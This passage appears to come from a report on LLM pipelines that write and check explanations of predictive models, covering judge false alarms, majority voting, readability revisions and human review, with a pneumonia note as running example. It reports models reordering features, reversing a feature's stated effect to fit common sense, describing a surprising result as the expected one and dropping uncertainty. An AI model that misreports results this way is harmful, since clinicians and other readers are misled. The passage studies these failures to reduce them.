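Some notes will still use hedges without numbers, and a judge model will misread some of them. He and Martens tried to reduce such mistakes by having five models extract the values and taking a majority vote, which usually helped. With Claude in the simplest design, only one explanation out of 100 still had a reported error. But the vote made DeepSeek's results worse in some designs, raising its reported errors from 5 to 9 in one of them, because DeepSeek was better than the other voters at reading ambiguous text. DeepSeek's own reading was correct for 13 of 18 explanations that the vote misread.

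False alarms can outnumber real errors when most notes are sound. Belem and colleagues' paired judge caught 91% of deliberate overstatements but also reported a difference in 13% of equally certain pairs. If 5 notes in 100 overstate their certainty, a judge with those error rates would correctly flag about 5 notes and wrongly flag about 12. An agent that automatically rewrites every flagged note could then spoil more notes than it fixes. The software could rewrite only notes with a wrong number or a large gap in certainty, and send the other flagged notes to a person.

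### Pressure to write readable prose

Developers also want notes that are easy to read, but making notes more readable can make them less accurate. He and Martens added an agent that suggested ways to make the explanations flow better. With Claude, the number of faulty explanations fell from 30 to 20 after one revision but rose to 28 after the next. Some suggestions grouped similar features, so the features were no longer in order of importance. Others reversed the stated effect of a feature to fit common sense.

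Even without such an agent, the writing model sometimes misreported a surprising result as the expected one. In the student data, having no family support raised the predicted chance of passing, but the model described it as a disadvantage. An agent could similarly misreport a high pneumonia score for a patient with no cough.

A model told to avoid technical language may leave out the uncertainty altogether. The prompt used by Chandrasekaran and colleagues forbids any mention of "coefficients, or internal mechanics". It asks the model to relate its interpretation to the patient's risk of death, but the sample answer gives no probability, only "multiple risk factors that collectively elevate their mortality risk". A judge model rated these explanations far higher than a plain list of feature contributions for helping a clinician make sense of the case (0.79 compared with 0.27), but barely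 higher for faithfulness (0.76 compared with 0.75). A prompt for the pneumonia note should instead list the technical details the model must keep, starting with the probability and its source.

Later steps can also undo a check. In the explanation process designed by Ramani and colleagues, a model compares the explanation with the predictor's data, then condenses the explanation into a short summary. Models often drop hedges and numbers when they summarize, so the check should come last.

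A person reading the final note may not catch what the software missed. When Ramani and colleagues showed their explanations to 22 chemists, the chemists' average agreement with the predictions rose from 3.58 to 3.75 out of 5. But when the chemists had to choose a substance's solubility range themselves, they were right only 17.9% of the time, no better than guessing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the explanations were right. A doctor reviewing the pneumonia note will do better with the log beside it, because they can compare "The scan shows pneumonia" with the logged 0.72 without reading the scan.
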